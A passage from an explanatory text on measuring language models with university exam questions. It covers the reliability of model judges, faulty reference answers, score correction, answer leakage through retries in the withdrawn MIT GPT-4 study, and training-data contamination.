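U-MATH also requires every part to be right. One of its problems gives the position of a particle as $s(t) = 2t^3 - 3t^2 - 12t + 8$ and asks for its velocity, its acceleration and the times when it speeds up and slows down. The velocity is $6t^2 - 6t - 12$ and the acceleration is $12t - 6$, and the particle speeds up when the two have the same sign. Algebraically, that happens when $t$ is between −1 and ½ or greater than 2. Time starts at zero, so the reference answer begins the first interval at 0. The problem's author reports that students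 often forget this. A human marker would probably take off a point or so for the mistake, but under question accuracy the whole answer scores zero.

Question accuracy is the better measure if someone intends to use the answer without checking it. The share of values correct is closer to an exam mark, but it doesn't include marks for method.

### Testing model judges on university mathematics

Chernyshev and colleagues built μ-MATH to measure how well models mark answers. They chose 271 text-only problems from U-MATH that were hard to mark and had four models solve each one, producing 1,084 solutions. Software that checks mathematical equivalence confirmed many of the correct solutions. Experts labelled the rest, about 40%, because the software sometimes failed to read a correct answer.

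Each judge received the problem, the reference answer and one solution, and had to decide whether the solution was correct. The main measure was the average of two F1 scores, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect ones. Each score rises with the number of solutions the judge correctly puts in that category and falls with the number it wrongly puts there or misses.

| Judge | Its own score on U-MATH text problems | Right solutions passed | Wrong solutions failed | F1 |
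|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 93.1% | 91.4% | 88.6% | 90.1% |
| o3-mini | 92.8% | 89.0% | 90.2% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.3% | 77.3% | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.7% | 62.5% | 89.5% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 68.7% | 80.9% | 66.8% | 74.0% |

Models that are good at solving problems aren't always good at grading solutions. DeepSeek-R1 solved nearly as many problems as o1, but it marked more than a fifth of the correct solutions as wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was even stricter. Qwen2.5-Math, which specializes in solving math problems, accepted a third of the wrong solutions.

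The prompt affected how well some older models judged answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro's F1 rose from 69.8% to 81.5% when the instructions listed the steps for comparing the answers, while the reasoning models' scores barely changed. Judges also tended to do better on solutions by Llama and worse on those by Qwen, which could distort a comparison between those two models.

These judges date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones are probably better. Chernyshev and colleagues also chose problems for their difficulty, so the error rates are higher than they would be on a typical set of answers.

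### Lecturers and model judges in Karlsruhe

*SciEx* (Dinh, Mullov and colleagues, 2024) used human marking from the start. It contains ten computer science exams from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, with 154 questions in German, English or both, 33 of which involve images. The questions range from multiple choice to proofs and algorithms. Seven models answered them, and the lecturers marked the 1,120 resulting answers as they would students' work.

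Claude 3 Opus averaged 59.4% across the exams, and GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, averaged 58.2%. Students averaged 45.3%. On the German grading scale, where 1.0 is best and 4.0 is the lowest pass, Claude earned 2.4 and students earned 3.1. Mixtral scored 41.1%, below the student average, but still passed with a 3.5.

The lecturers did not know which model had written an answer, but they knew it came from a model, because students write by hand. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased the marks. The models also had no time limit and tended to write long answers, which increases the chance that something in them earns a point.

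The researchers then tested whether models could mark the exams instead of the lecturers. GPT-4V's marks for whole exams had a correlation of 0.948 with the lecturers', where 1 means the two sets rise and fall together perfectly. For single questions, the best correlations were only about 0.7. Here too, errors on single questions partly cancel in the exam total.

A high correlation does not mean the marks are the same, because a judge that added ten points to every lecturer's mark would still have a correlation of 1. GPT-4V gave Qwen 42.0% and Claude 57.7%, while the lecturers gave them 35.4% and 59.4%. These differences put Qwen above Mixtral in GPT-4V's ranking, the reverse of the lecturers' order.

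The weaker judges showed clear biases. With no reference answer or marked examples, Mixtral gave full marks to 67.6% of answers, and the lecturers agreed with fewer than one in five of them. When the prompt included one marked answer to the same question, Mixtral and GPT-4V gave the new answer the same mark as the example about a quarter of the time. Without reference answers, GPT-4V always ranked itself above Claude, although the lecturers ranked Claude slightly higher. GPT-4 also marked its own answers in the withdrawn 2023 paper on MIT's curriculum.

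### Marking proofs

A proof has no final value to extract, so the judge has to follow the whole argument. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 272 proof problems at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs, and 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours marking them. Where possible, two experts marked each proof and a third settled disagreements.

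The experts scored answers 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1, with 0.9 or more counting as a pass. A proof with a small omission can get 0.9, but one with a small error gets 0.75. In one graph problem that uses sets containing half of the $n$ vertices, a proof that ignores the possibility of an odd $n$ can still get 0.9. A proof that applies the problem's assumption to sets of the wrong size, without acknowledging that this step needs justification, gets 0.75.

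The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Three of the seven model judges did as follows:

| Judge | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% |

DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate was the closest to the experts', but it also failed 12.3% of the sound proofs, more than any other judge. Its pass rate is the result of both mistakes:

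$$0.677 \times (1 - 0.123) + 0.323 \times 0.396 \approx 0.722$$

The judges were too generous in some subjects and too harsh in others. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick gave scores that were on average 0.36 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's were 0.14 too low, apparently because it penalised proofs for skipping routine steps that experts accept.

A more detailed marking scheme barely changed how closely the AI judge agreed with experts. Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a scheme that penalised advanced theorems used without proof, as an undergraduate course might, and its correlation with the experts went from 0.69 to 0.67. The experts had marked by the more permissive scheme, so this doesn't show that the stricter one was worse, but it does suggest that the change mostly had little effect on the judge's marking. In a real course this would be a problem,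 because the rules about which theorems students may use are often unwritten, as *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) points out.

Some benchmark builders still use human markers. For *GTBench* (2026), a set of problems from a graph theory curriculum, three experienced university markers graded all 11 graduate-level proof problems because the builders did not think a model judge alone was reliable enough. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that the best inexpensive open-weight models match leading models on pass/fail marking at 1% to 10% of the cost. Requiring every model judge on a panel to agree made a pass more trustworthy, while a majority vote passed more of the sound proofs.

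A computer can check each step of a proof written in the language Lean, so grading it doesn't require a judge. But course questions and answers are in ordinary prose, and translating them into Lean takes a lot of work, which limits the size of Lean problem collections.

### Faulty reference solutions

All these methods assume that the question makes sense and the reference solution is right. Ansari and colleagues checked this for six physics benchmarks. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol on four of them and asked physics PhD students to work out why each answer marked wrong had been marked that way.

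| Benchmark | Questions tested | Marked wrong | Faulty question or reference | Marking error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *UGPhysics* | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |

Of the 250 answers marked wrong, only 12 were the model's mistakes. Marking errors were most common on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which use rule-based markers. UGPhysics uses a model judge as well as rules, and most of its errors came from faulty questions and solutions.

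Some of the faults are easy to see. One question from Humanity's Last Exam asks for the value of

$$\frac{1 - \cos\theta_{14}}{1 - \cos\theta_{34}},$$

where the angles are between stars in the sky. The reference answer is $-\sqrt{2}$. A cosine is never more than 1, so this ratio can't be negative, and the correct value is $2 - \sqrt{2}$. A question in PRISM-Physics asks for an electron's time of flight without giving a distance, a speed or any other data from which to calculate it.

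Other faults depend on how the reader interprets a question. *UGPhysics* includes a question on whether a particle on a damped spring can return to its equilibrium position faster when the damping is below the critical level. The reference answer is no, which is right if the particle must settle there without overshooting. But a less damped particle can pass through the position sooner, and the question doesn't rule out overshooting.

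Two expert reviewers checked 196 of the 250 cases and chose the same label for 71% of them. A third reviewer settled the rest. Most of the disagreements were only over whether to blame the question or the marking. In 22 of the 196 cases (11%), the two reviewers disagreed about whether the model was at fault.

The audit probably makes the models look somewhat too good, because the reviewers checked only answers that had been marked wrong. They would have missed any wrong answer that the marker accepted, and any faulty question on which the model's answer matched the reference. Removing the faulty questions also raises the score automatically, since all of them had been marked wrong. In the *UGPhysics* run, the model was right on 78 of 100 questions, and dropping the 18 faulty ones makes that 78 of 82, or 95%. Ansari and colleagues then ran the model four more times on the remaining 82 questions,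 and it averaged 92.1%.

Errors in reference answers are common in other benchmarks too. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) examined nine widely used benchmarks and found ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and marking errors. Several of the wrong keys treated percentage growth or depreciation as linear. Ansari and colleagues also cite an audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were wrong. Writing out a full solution helps to catch mistakes early. Contributors to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) had to do this for their own questions, and several found that their original answer was wrong.

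As on MMLU, wrong reference answers limit the best possible score. If 18 questions in 100 are faulty, a perfect model that never matched the reference answers to those questions would score 82%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.5% on the original *UGPhysics* sample, so it must have matched the reference on some of the faulty questions. It may have guessed what an ambiguous question meant or learned the published answer. On the corrected set, GPT-5.6 Sol overtook it, by 92.1% to 90.9%. The difference is only about one question, but it shows that faulty questions can change a ranking as well as lower every model's score.

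### Correcting a score for marking errors

If researchers know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can estimate what the score would have been with perfect marking. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a method originally developed for medical tests. Let $\theta$ be the true share of correct responses, $q_1$ the share of right responses that the judge passes and $q_0$ the share of wrong responses that it fails. The expected measured score $p$ is then

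$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta),$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

In CFE-Bench, the extraction method passed 179 of Gemini 3 Flash's 305 text responses. Adding the 4.75 correct responses it failed and subtracting the 1.25 incorrect ones it passed gives about 182.5 that the experts considered correct and 122.5 that they didn't. The method therefore passed 97.4% of the correct responses ($q_1 = 1 - 4.75/182.5$) and failed 99.0% of the incorrect ones ($q_0 = 1 - 1.25/122.5$).

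The same judge gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 64.9% on these questions. If it makes mistakes at the same rates on that model's responses, the corrected score is

$$\frac{0.649 + 0.990 - 1}{0.990 + 0.974 - 1} \approx 0.663,$$

or 66.3%. Lee and colleagues also give a formula for the uncertainty, which combines the size of the test with the number of responses that people marked. Here it gives a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 72%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from having only 305 questions, so the correction of 1.4 points is small by comparison.

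The correction would be much larger for the judge that compared whole solutions. By the same calculation, it passed 94.0% of right responses and failed 83.3% of wrong ones. A weak model that answered only 10% of the questions correctly would get a measured score of about

$$0.940 \times 0.10 + 0.167 \times 0.90 \approx 0.244,$$

more than twice its true score. A model that answered 60% correctly would get about 63%. The judge therefore makes weak models look closer to strong ones than they are. Above a true score of about 73%, it would start to underrate models instead, because there would be fewer wrong responses for it to pass and more right ones for it to fail.

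The judge's error rates have to be measured on responses like those being scored. Chernyshev and colleagues used o3-mini to mark U-MATH, where o1 scored 93.1% on the text problems. On μ-MATH, o3-mini passed 89.0% of right solutions and failed 90.2% of wrong ones. Putting those rates into the formula gives o1 a corrected score of 105%, which is impossible. The rates can't apply to U-MATH as a whole, because μ-MATH contains the problems that are hardest to mark. It is better to have experts mark a random sample of the responses being scored and estimate the rates from that. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the judge passes 90% of right responses and fails 70% of wrong ones. Getting a confidence interval less than 10 points wide then takes about 200 human-marked responses, even with an unlimited number of test questions.

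## When the test procedure gives the answer away

Marking mistakes usually distort only the final score. They do more damage when testers act on the marks during the test, for example by letting the model retry whenever it gets a question wrong. The score then depends partly on the testers' knowledge of the answers.

Answer leakage means that the correct answer influences a model's response during the test. Testers can cause it by putting the answer in the prompt, perhaps inside a solved example that closely resembles the question. They can also cause it by checking each response against the reference solution and asking again until one matches, even if the model never sees the solution.

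Contamination differs from leakage in that the test questions or their solutions were in the model's training data. Unpublished questions protect against contamination but not against leakage, because the testers still have the solutions and may reveal them during the test. Leakage is easier to fix because researchers can correct the procedure and rerun the test, whereas they can't readily remove what a model learned from an exam. Leakage is also easier to find if the researchers publish their prompts and code.

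Two well-known cases involve MIT courses, and the computer scientist Iddo Drori was an author of both studies.

### Codex on mathematics courses

Drori and Verma (2021), in *Solving Linear Algebra by Program Synthesis*, reported perfect accuracy on questions from linear algebra courses at MIT and Columbia University. They used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on text and then on code. Codex wrote a program for each question, and the researchers ran the program to get the answer.

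Drori, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *A Neural Network Solves and Generates Mathematics Problems by Program Synthesis*, extended this to six MIT courses, with 25 random questions from each. A version from January 2022 again reported a perfect score. But when Codex failed on the original wording, a person could rewrite the question. In one calculus question, a bacteria population is 4,000 at time zero and grows at a rate of $1000 \cdot 2^t$ per hour. The population after one hour is

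$$4000 + \int_0^1 1000 \cdot 2^t \, dt = 4000 + \frac{1000}{\ln 2} \approx 5443.$$

The rewritten prompt for Codex included instructions to integrate from 0 to 1 and then add the initial population. The question mainly tests whether students can work out these steps, so a student with the same hint would have little left to do.

The final version of the study counts automatic and manual solutions separately. Of its 265 questions, 175 come from the six MIT courses and Columbia's Computational Linear Algebra course, and 90 come from MATH, a collection of school competition problems. Codex solved 71% zero-shot and 81% after the researchers added solved examples. People wrote the prompts for the other 19%. GPT-3, which answered in text without running code, got 18.8% of the course questions right zero-shot and 30.8% with solved examples and step-by-step reasoning.

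The automatic procedure first added a phrase such as "write a program using SymPy" to the question. SymPy is a Python library that does algebra and calculus with symbols. If Codex's program didn't solve the question, the system added the most similar question Codex had already solved, along with its program, to the prompt as an example. If the new program also did "not output the correct answer", the system added another example. One question, on the maximum power in a resistor, apparently took five examples.

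### Davis's objections

Davis (2022), in *Limits of an AI program for solving college math problems*, called the system impressive but its description "very much overstated". His most serious objection was that the researchers added solved examples only when the zero-shot attempt had failed, and he couldn't see how the system could detect the failure.

The system could have learned legitimately that an attempt had failed if the program crashed. But if crashes were its only signal, some programs would have run without crashing and printed wrong answers, and the researchers reported no such cases. Davis thought it much more likely that the system was using the recorded correct answer to decide when to try again. He called this cheating in a technical sense, and attributed it to sloppiness rather than intent. The researchers' description supports him, at least for the later examples, because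 the system added those when a program did not give the correct answer.

This affects the ten points between 71% and 81%. A student using Codex would not know which 29% of the answers were wrong, so they would have to use solved examples for every question, which might make some right answers wrong. If that happened to one in twenty of the right answers, the score would be about 77%. The published numbers don't show whether the actual score would be higher or lower.

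The zero-shot score of 71% doesn't depend on these retries, but some of the zero-shot prompts contain more than a stock phrase. The prompt for a Columbia question about the nullity of a matrix includes the formula, "the number of columns minus the rank", which a student would have to remember.

Davis also had several objections that don't involve leakage:

- Codex translated the questions into code, and SymPy did the mathematics. (Many of the programs actually used NumPy, a library for numerical calculation, but the point is the same.)
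- The system can't handle questions with images or questions that ask for a proof, so 81% is not a score on university mathematics as a whole.
- Some answers were not in the form that the question asked for. One question asks the student to describe the graph of $10 - \sqrt{x^2 + y^2}$, which is a cone pointing upwards, and the system drew a picture. Another asks for a derivative "using the definition of a derivative", and the system called SymPy's built-in differentiation command.
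- The "explanations" mostly restate the code line by line.
- A program for an infinite series calculated something irrelevant, ignored the result and printed "The series converges", which happens to be true.

The last objection matters more when the testers know the answer. If they keep asking until the output matches, they will also accept programs that get there by luck. In one calculus question, the radius of a sphere grows at 4 mm per second, and the student has to find how fast the volume is growing when the diameter is 80 mm. The radius is then 40 mm, so the answer is

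$$4\pi r^2 \cdot \frac{dr}{dt} = 4\pi \cdot 40^2 \cdot 4 = 25{,}600\pi.$$

Codex's program used 80 for the radius, which makes the area four times too large, but it also left out the growth rate of 4, so the two mistakes cancel exactly. The researchers accepted the solution and list it among those that needed manual work.

### The unseen Columbia course

Drori and colleagues used the Columbia course to check for overfitting, which here means that the model had memorised its training data. The course's questions were not online, so Codex could not have seen them in training, and the team concluded that overfitting did not explain their strong results.

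Testing on the Columbia questions is a reasonable check for contamination, although many of them are routine exercises, such as inverting a two-by-two matrix, and Codex's training data certainly included plenty of those. It doesn't check for leakage, because the researchers had the Columbia answers and used the same procedure to decide when to add an example.

Some published programs for this course also don't produce the recorded answers. One question requires the least-squares solution to three equations in two unknowns, meaning the values that come closest to satisfying all three. The recorded answer, (−3, 5), is right, but the program calls a NumPy function that requires as many equations as unknowns, so it would stop with an error. Another question requires the values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ that make a matrix symmetric. The program checks only the first row, which gives $b = 0$ and $c =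 2$ but doesn't determine $a$. The recorded answer includes $a = 2$.

Both questions count as automatic zero-shot successes. The researchers may have printed the wrong code, since the explanation of the least-squares program mentions a different function that would have worked. Only 25 questions come from the course, so each one is worth four percentage points.

### A perfect score on the MIT curriculum

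Zhang, Florin and colleagues (2023) collected 4,550 question parts, with solutions, from problem sets, midterms and finals in 30 MIT mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science courses that students needed for a degree. In *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models*, they reported that GPT-4 scored 100% on a random test set of 288 questions without images.

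It reached that score in stages, with each row of this table adding something to the row above:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 90% |
| With similar solved questions in the prompt | 93% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 95% |
| With GPT-4 criticising its own answer | 97% |
| With GPT-4 answering as various experts | 100% |

For each test question, a program found the three most similar questions from the same collection and put them in the prompt with their solutions. GPT-4 also marked each response by comparing it with the reference solution. If it marked a response wrong, the system moved on to the next method.

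In this design, a question that passes at one stage skips the later ones. Each new method can therefore raise the score but never lower it, even if it is worse than the method before it.

The results for the whole collection should also have raised doubts. GPT-4 scored 90% zero-shot on 2,946 text parts and 79% on 879 parts with images, but the version that researchers could generally use in June 2023 accepted only text. Some of the parts with images may be answerable without the picture, but 79% seems too many. GPT-4 also did better on open questions (91%), where the marker has to use judgement, than on multiple choice (81%), where it only has to compare letters. Lenient marking would produce that pattern, although the open questions could also have been easier.

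### What three students found

The paper appeared on 15 June 2023 and spread quickly on social media. Three MIT undergraduates, Raunak Chowdhuri, Neil Deshmukh and David Koplow, read it the next day and became suspicious of the dataset within two hours. They wrote that GPT-4 had been able to cheat like a student "fed the answers to a test right before taking it". The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 published a detailed account of their critique, including the code, in *GPT-4拿MIT满分遭质疑!爆火论文数据集漏洞百出,马库斯、LeCun震惊* (2023).

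A check of the test set found at least ten questions, about 4% of the total, that nobody could answer from the information given. One involves comparing the weights of two disks and is described as a variation on "problem 2", which isn't included. Another requires access to an interactive terminal, and a third is a statement with no question. A perfect score on a set like this means that something is wrong with either the test or the marking.

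They also found 14 duplicates among the 288 questions, some identical and others differing by a few characters. To check whether the solved examples in the prompts also duplicated test questions, they wrote a program that finds the longest run of characters shared by a question and an example, then divides the run's length by the length of the shorter text. A result of 1 means that one text contains the whole of the other. Many examples were identical or nearly identical to the question they were supposed to help with, so those prompts contained the solution.

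This is predictable when the search for similar questions covers a collection of exam parts. The calculus course alone has 203 questions split into 495 parts, and the part most similar to part (b) is quite likely to be part (a) of the same question, or the same question from another year's exam.

The code also shows how the retries worked. For each question, GPT-4 named three experts, and the system then went through the following steps for each expert:

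1. It tried up to three prompts, which were a zero-shot prompt, one with the solved examples, and one with the examples and step-by-step reasoning. It stopped when the marker accepted a response.
2. If all three failed, it asked GPT-4 to find problems with its last answer and improve it.
3. If that failed too, it asked GPT-4 for feedback on "the following incorrect answer" and then for another attempt.

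The test procedure allows up to 15 marked responses per question. The last step tells the model that its answer was wrong, which the model could only know from the reference solution.

The zero-shot prompt also had a bug. The code swapped two inputs, so the prompt gave GPT-4 the exam question as its identity and an expert's name as the question to answer. This makes it hard to say what those responses measured.

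### The replication and the withdrawal

Chowdhuri and colleagues reran GPT-4 on the questions, giving it one zero-shot attempt at each, and had graded 96 answers when they posted their results. About 58% were correct and about 32% were incorrect. The rest were either graded mostly correct or were answers to invalid questions. AIM's *The Rise of Lame LLM Papers* gives a different figure for their result, 62.5%.

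The researchers graded the answers themselves, with help from volunteers with doctoral-level expertise, and warned that they had not double-checked the grading. With 96 questions, the margin of error is about ten points either way, and 90% is far outside that range.

If GPT-4 really got 58% right in one attempt, the marker must have passed a share $f$ of the wrong answers to bring the score up to 90%:

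$$0.58 + 0.42f = 0.90, \quad \text{so} \quad f \approx 0.76.$$

In the tests of model judges already described, GPT-4 was more reliable than a marker that passes three quarters of wrong answers. It therefore seems more likely that something else had also gone wrong, such as the "zero-shot" figure including more than one attempt. The published results aren't enough to tell.

On 24 June, three of the paper's co-authors, the MIT professors Armando Solar-Lezama, Tonio Buonassisi and Yoon Kim, released a statement. According to Wccftech (2023), they wrote that Drori had posted the paper "without the consent of many of his co-authors" and after they had told him about problems that he should correct first. They also wrote that "GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree."

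According to a Chronicle of Higher Education report summarised in iSchools' *News Feature* (2023), Solar-Lezama also said that instructors had not given permission to use their course materials, although Drori had assured him that they had. Drori withdrew the paper the same day, nine days after posting it on the website arXiv. The reason given there is that the authors did not receive permission to release the data or the model they had trained on it. The notice doesn't mention the scoring.

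The students claimed only that this paper had not shown that a language model could pass MIT's courses. Models have improved so much since 2023 that whether GPT-4 could pass the courses is mostly of historical interest. But anyone can make the same mistakes when testing a newer model, and readers are now less likely to be suspicious of a high score.

### The arithmetic of retries

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the marker accepts a wrong answer with probability $f$. If the marker always accepts right answers, the chance that it accepts any one attempt is

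$$a = p + (1-p)f.$$

If the attempts are independent and the system stops at the first accepted answer, the chance that a question ends up accepted after at most $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-a)^n.$$

With the students' 58% for $p$ and 10% for $f$, $a$ is 62.2%. The score then rises like this:

| Attempts allowed | Accepted | Accepted and right | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.2% | 58.0% | 4.2% |
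| 2 | 85.7% | 79.9% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 94.6% | 88.2% | 6.4% |
| 4 | 98.0% | 91.3% | 6.6% |

Allowing four attempts raises the model's score from 58% to 98%. Most of the increase comes from the retries, not from marking errors, since even a perfect marker would accept 96.9% after four attempts. A student without the solutions would not know which of the four answers to hand in, so the procedure is not justified by the third column, which shows that the model produced a correct answer to 91% of the questions.

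Real attempts are not independent. A model that misunderstands a question will often misunderstand it again. In the extreme case, it gets 58% of the questions right every time and the rest wrong every time. Retries then only give the marker more chances to make a mistake, and the score after four attempts is

$$0.58 + 0.42\,(1 - 0.9^4) \approx 0.72.$$

The true figure will be between 72% and 98%, and closer to 98% if the prompts differ enough to produce different answers. With 15 attempts, the range is 91% to nearly 100%.

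The unanswerable questions help test this explanation. The model can't get them right except by luck, so they pass only if the marker accepts a wrong answer by mistake. With a 10% error rate and 15 attempts, each question passes with probability $1 - 0.9^{15} \approx 0.79$, and all ten pass with probability of about $0.79^{10}$, or 10%. A perfect score on these questions therefore needs a fairly lucky run, a more lenient marker, or examples that contained the reference solutions. The duplicates suggest that the examples played a part.

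Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to pass by retrying. Someone who knows nothing about the subject, but is told after each wrong guess that it was wrong, can eliminate one option at a time and will answer any four-option question correctly by the fourth try. A guesser who forgets earlier tries has a $1 - 0.75^4 \approx 68\%$ chance of success after four attempts and a 98.7% chance after 15. The model was closer to the forgetful guesser, because most of the attempts in the MIT code started a new conversation. About 16% of the test set, or roughly 46 questions, was multiple choice, and pure guessing with 15 attempts per question would be expected to fail fewer than one of them.

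The same effect raised the figure that EPFL's researchers got by counting a question as solved if any of the eight prompting strategies worked.

### Retrying without the answers

A test procedure can allow several attempts without leaking the answer, as long as neither the decision to try again nor the choice between answers depends on the reference solution.

It is fine to average several runs, as the Kaiserslautern group did with o3, or to take a majority vote of a model's multiple-choice answers. A model can also check a solution by putting it back into the original equation, or rewrite a program that crashed, as a careful student would in an exam.

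Self-checking may not help much, though. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models could improve their answers by revising them. Scores improved significantly when the researchers used the correct answer to decide when a model should stop revising. When the models had to decide for themselves, accuracy fell for every model on every benchmark, presumably because they changed right answers to wrong ones. The gain therefore came from using the correct answers. Today's reasoning models are trained to check their work as they go and are much better at it, so we can't infer the size of the effect today from the 2023 results.

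Some courses allow retries, as the Illinois physics and aerospace courses do for homework. An AI system's score with retries can fairly be compared with students' homework marks in such courses, but not with their exam marks.

The ETH Zurich researchers submitted the best of several answers, which is harder to defend because someone who knows the subject has to pick the best one.

Choosing between prompts can also leak a little, because researchers learn from the marks which wording works. The researcher known as hardmaru, quoted by 新智元, complained that people increasingly keep trying prompts on a known test and report the best one, which amounts to telling the model indirectly what to answer. If eight prompts were equally good, with a true accuracy of 60%, each score on 288 questions would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. The best of the eight would average about 64%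 if the scores were independent, but scores from one model on the same questions are correlated, so the gain would be smaller. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting the score on another.

### A checklist for reading a reported score

Most leaks of this kind show up in the methods section or the code, if the researchers have published it. These questions will catch most of them:

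- How many responses did the model give to each question, and which one counted? If the researchers report only the result after retries, look for the score on the first attempt.
- How did the system know that an attempt had failed? A crashed program or a failed self-check is a good reason to try again. "If the question is not solved" usually means that someone looked at the answer.
- Where did the solved examples come from? If they came from the same collection as the test, the researchers should have removed duplicates and other parts of the same question.
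- Did a person rewrite any questions after seeing the model fail? If so, compare the new wording with the old and see how much of the solution it contains.
- Did the researchers settle on the prompt before they ran the test?
- Does the score only ever go up as the researchers add methods? That happens when they retry only the failures.
- Has a person checked a random sample of the marks, including the answers that passed?
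- Is the score too good? Most large sets contain a few faulty questions, so a score of 100% is suspicious in itself.

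## When the model has seen the exam in training

A tester can pass every check on that list and still report an inflated score, because the model may have seen the questions in training. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) compares two students who both score 92%, one by reasoning through every question and the other by reading the answer key beforehand. An examiner can ask who had access to the key, but outsiders can rarely inspect the data a company used to train its model.

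### Four degrees of exposure

MATH, the collection of school competition problems, includes the question "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" The answer is 81. A model's training data could help with this question to four different degrees:

- **The exact question with its solution.** The model can answer from memory.
- **A reworded copy.** MATH's own training set asks how many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11, as Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*.
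- **A close relative.** The same question about multiples of 13 has a different answer, 69, but the same method.
- **Ordinary textbook coverage.** A textbook explains that the number of multiples of $k$ up to $n$ is $n/k$, rounded down.

Students practise on past papers too, often because the instructor handed them out. An exam is a sample of the questions an instructor could have set, and good preparation improves a student's performance on all of them. Exposure counts as study if it would raise the mark just as much on a new exam from the same syllabus, and as contamination to the extent that it raises the mark only on this one. Finding this year's exam online, even a reworded copy, is therefore contamination, unlike reading the textbook.

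Contamination is harder to judge when a test question closely resembles a training question but isn't identical to it. Yang and colleagues found two age puzzles, one in a test set and one in training data, that differ only in names and numbers. In both, the answer is half of one person's future age plus twice their present age, so a model could learn that method without being able to solve any other puzzle about ages. The researchers left open whether this is contamination. The Illinois aerospace instructors reused homework problems with new numbers in their final exam, so they evidently regarded this kind of practice as study.

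*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) sets a stricter standard, counting a result as contaminated if the model has seen closely related information that is enough to point to the right answer. But a student who has done the assigned reading has also seen such information, so most good exam results would be contaminated by this standard.

The amount of practice also matters. A student works through a handful of past papers, and the instructor usually knows which ones and sets questions that go a little beyond them. A model may have been trained on most of the past papers posted online, so an exam that tests a student's problem-solving can mostly test the model's recall.

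### Why course questions get out

Instructors post problem sets with solutions and reuse the questions that worked well. Students upload the problem sets and solutions to homework-help sites. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups among the ways test questions reach training data. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), the paper on Google's Minerva models, describes a search of the training data for text resembling MATH questions. Many of the closest matches came from homework-help sites, although none was an actual MATH question.

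Test questions can also reach a model through training data that another model generated. Yang and colleagues examined CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises that an OpenAI model had generated for training, and found reworded versions of 21 tasks from HumanEval, a well-known programming test. Those tasks make up 12.8% of the test.

Repeated use makes a question more reliable, but also more likely to appear in training data. A new question is unlikely to have that problem, but nobody has tried it out. Landsburg's arithmetic error came to light only after he had published his economics questions.

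According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), easy questions are more likely to appear word for word in training data than hard ones written by specialists. A first-year calculus exam is therefore probably more contaminated than a graduate one. This may have little effect on the score, though, because current models would get most of the easy questions right anyway.

A popular benchmark becomes a less reliable measure even if nobody trains on it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) points out that developers keep the techniques that raise its score, so over time their methods come to suit that test.

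### Searching the training data

The oldest check for contamination is to search the training data for short runs of words from each test question. OpenAI counted a shared run of 13 words as contamination for GPT-3, and a shared run of 50 characters for GPT-4. The search is fast, but it finds only near-exact copies. It also wrongly flags some multiple-choice questions, because unrelated questions often share a set of options such as "True, True" and "False, False".

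Yang and colleagues showed how much it can miss. They had a language model reword the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, and trained Llama 2 13B, a fairly small model, on the reworded set 16 times. Its score on the original questions rose from 54.8% to 85.9%, about the level of GPT-4. Training on a Chinese translation instead raised the score to 80.9%.

A search for shared runs of ten words caught none of the reworded questions, because the program that produced them kept rewording each question until the search no longer flagged it. The study found that such rewordings are easy to produce and still teach a model the answers. A model is unlikely to be trained on a test 16 times by accident, so the 31-point gain is closer to a worst case than to a typical one.

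Searching by meaning works better. A program turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its content, and flags pairs of texts whose lists are similar. But the cut-off for similarity is hard to set. One that suited abstract algebra missed reworded sociology questions, and a lower one flagged many unrelated algebra questions. Yang and colleagues got the best results by using this search to find the most similar training texts and then asking GPT-4 whether each was a rewording of the test question.

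Searches of several public training sets with this method found versions of 769 of MATH's 5,000 test questions in one collection of mathematics exercises. Two general collections each contained versions of only about 0.5% of MMLU's questions. All of these searches require the training data, which most companies keep secret.

### Testing the model itself

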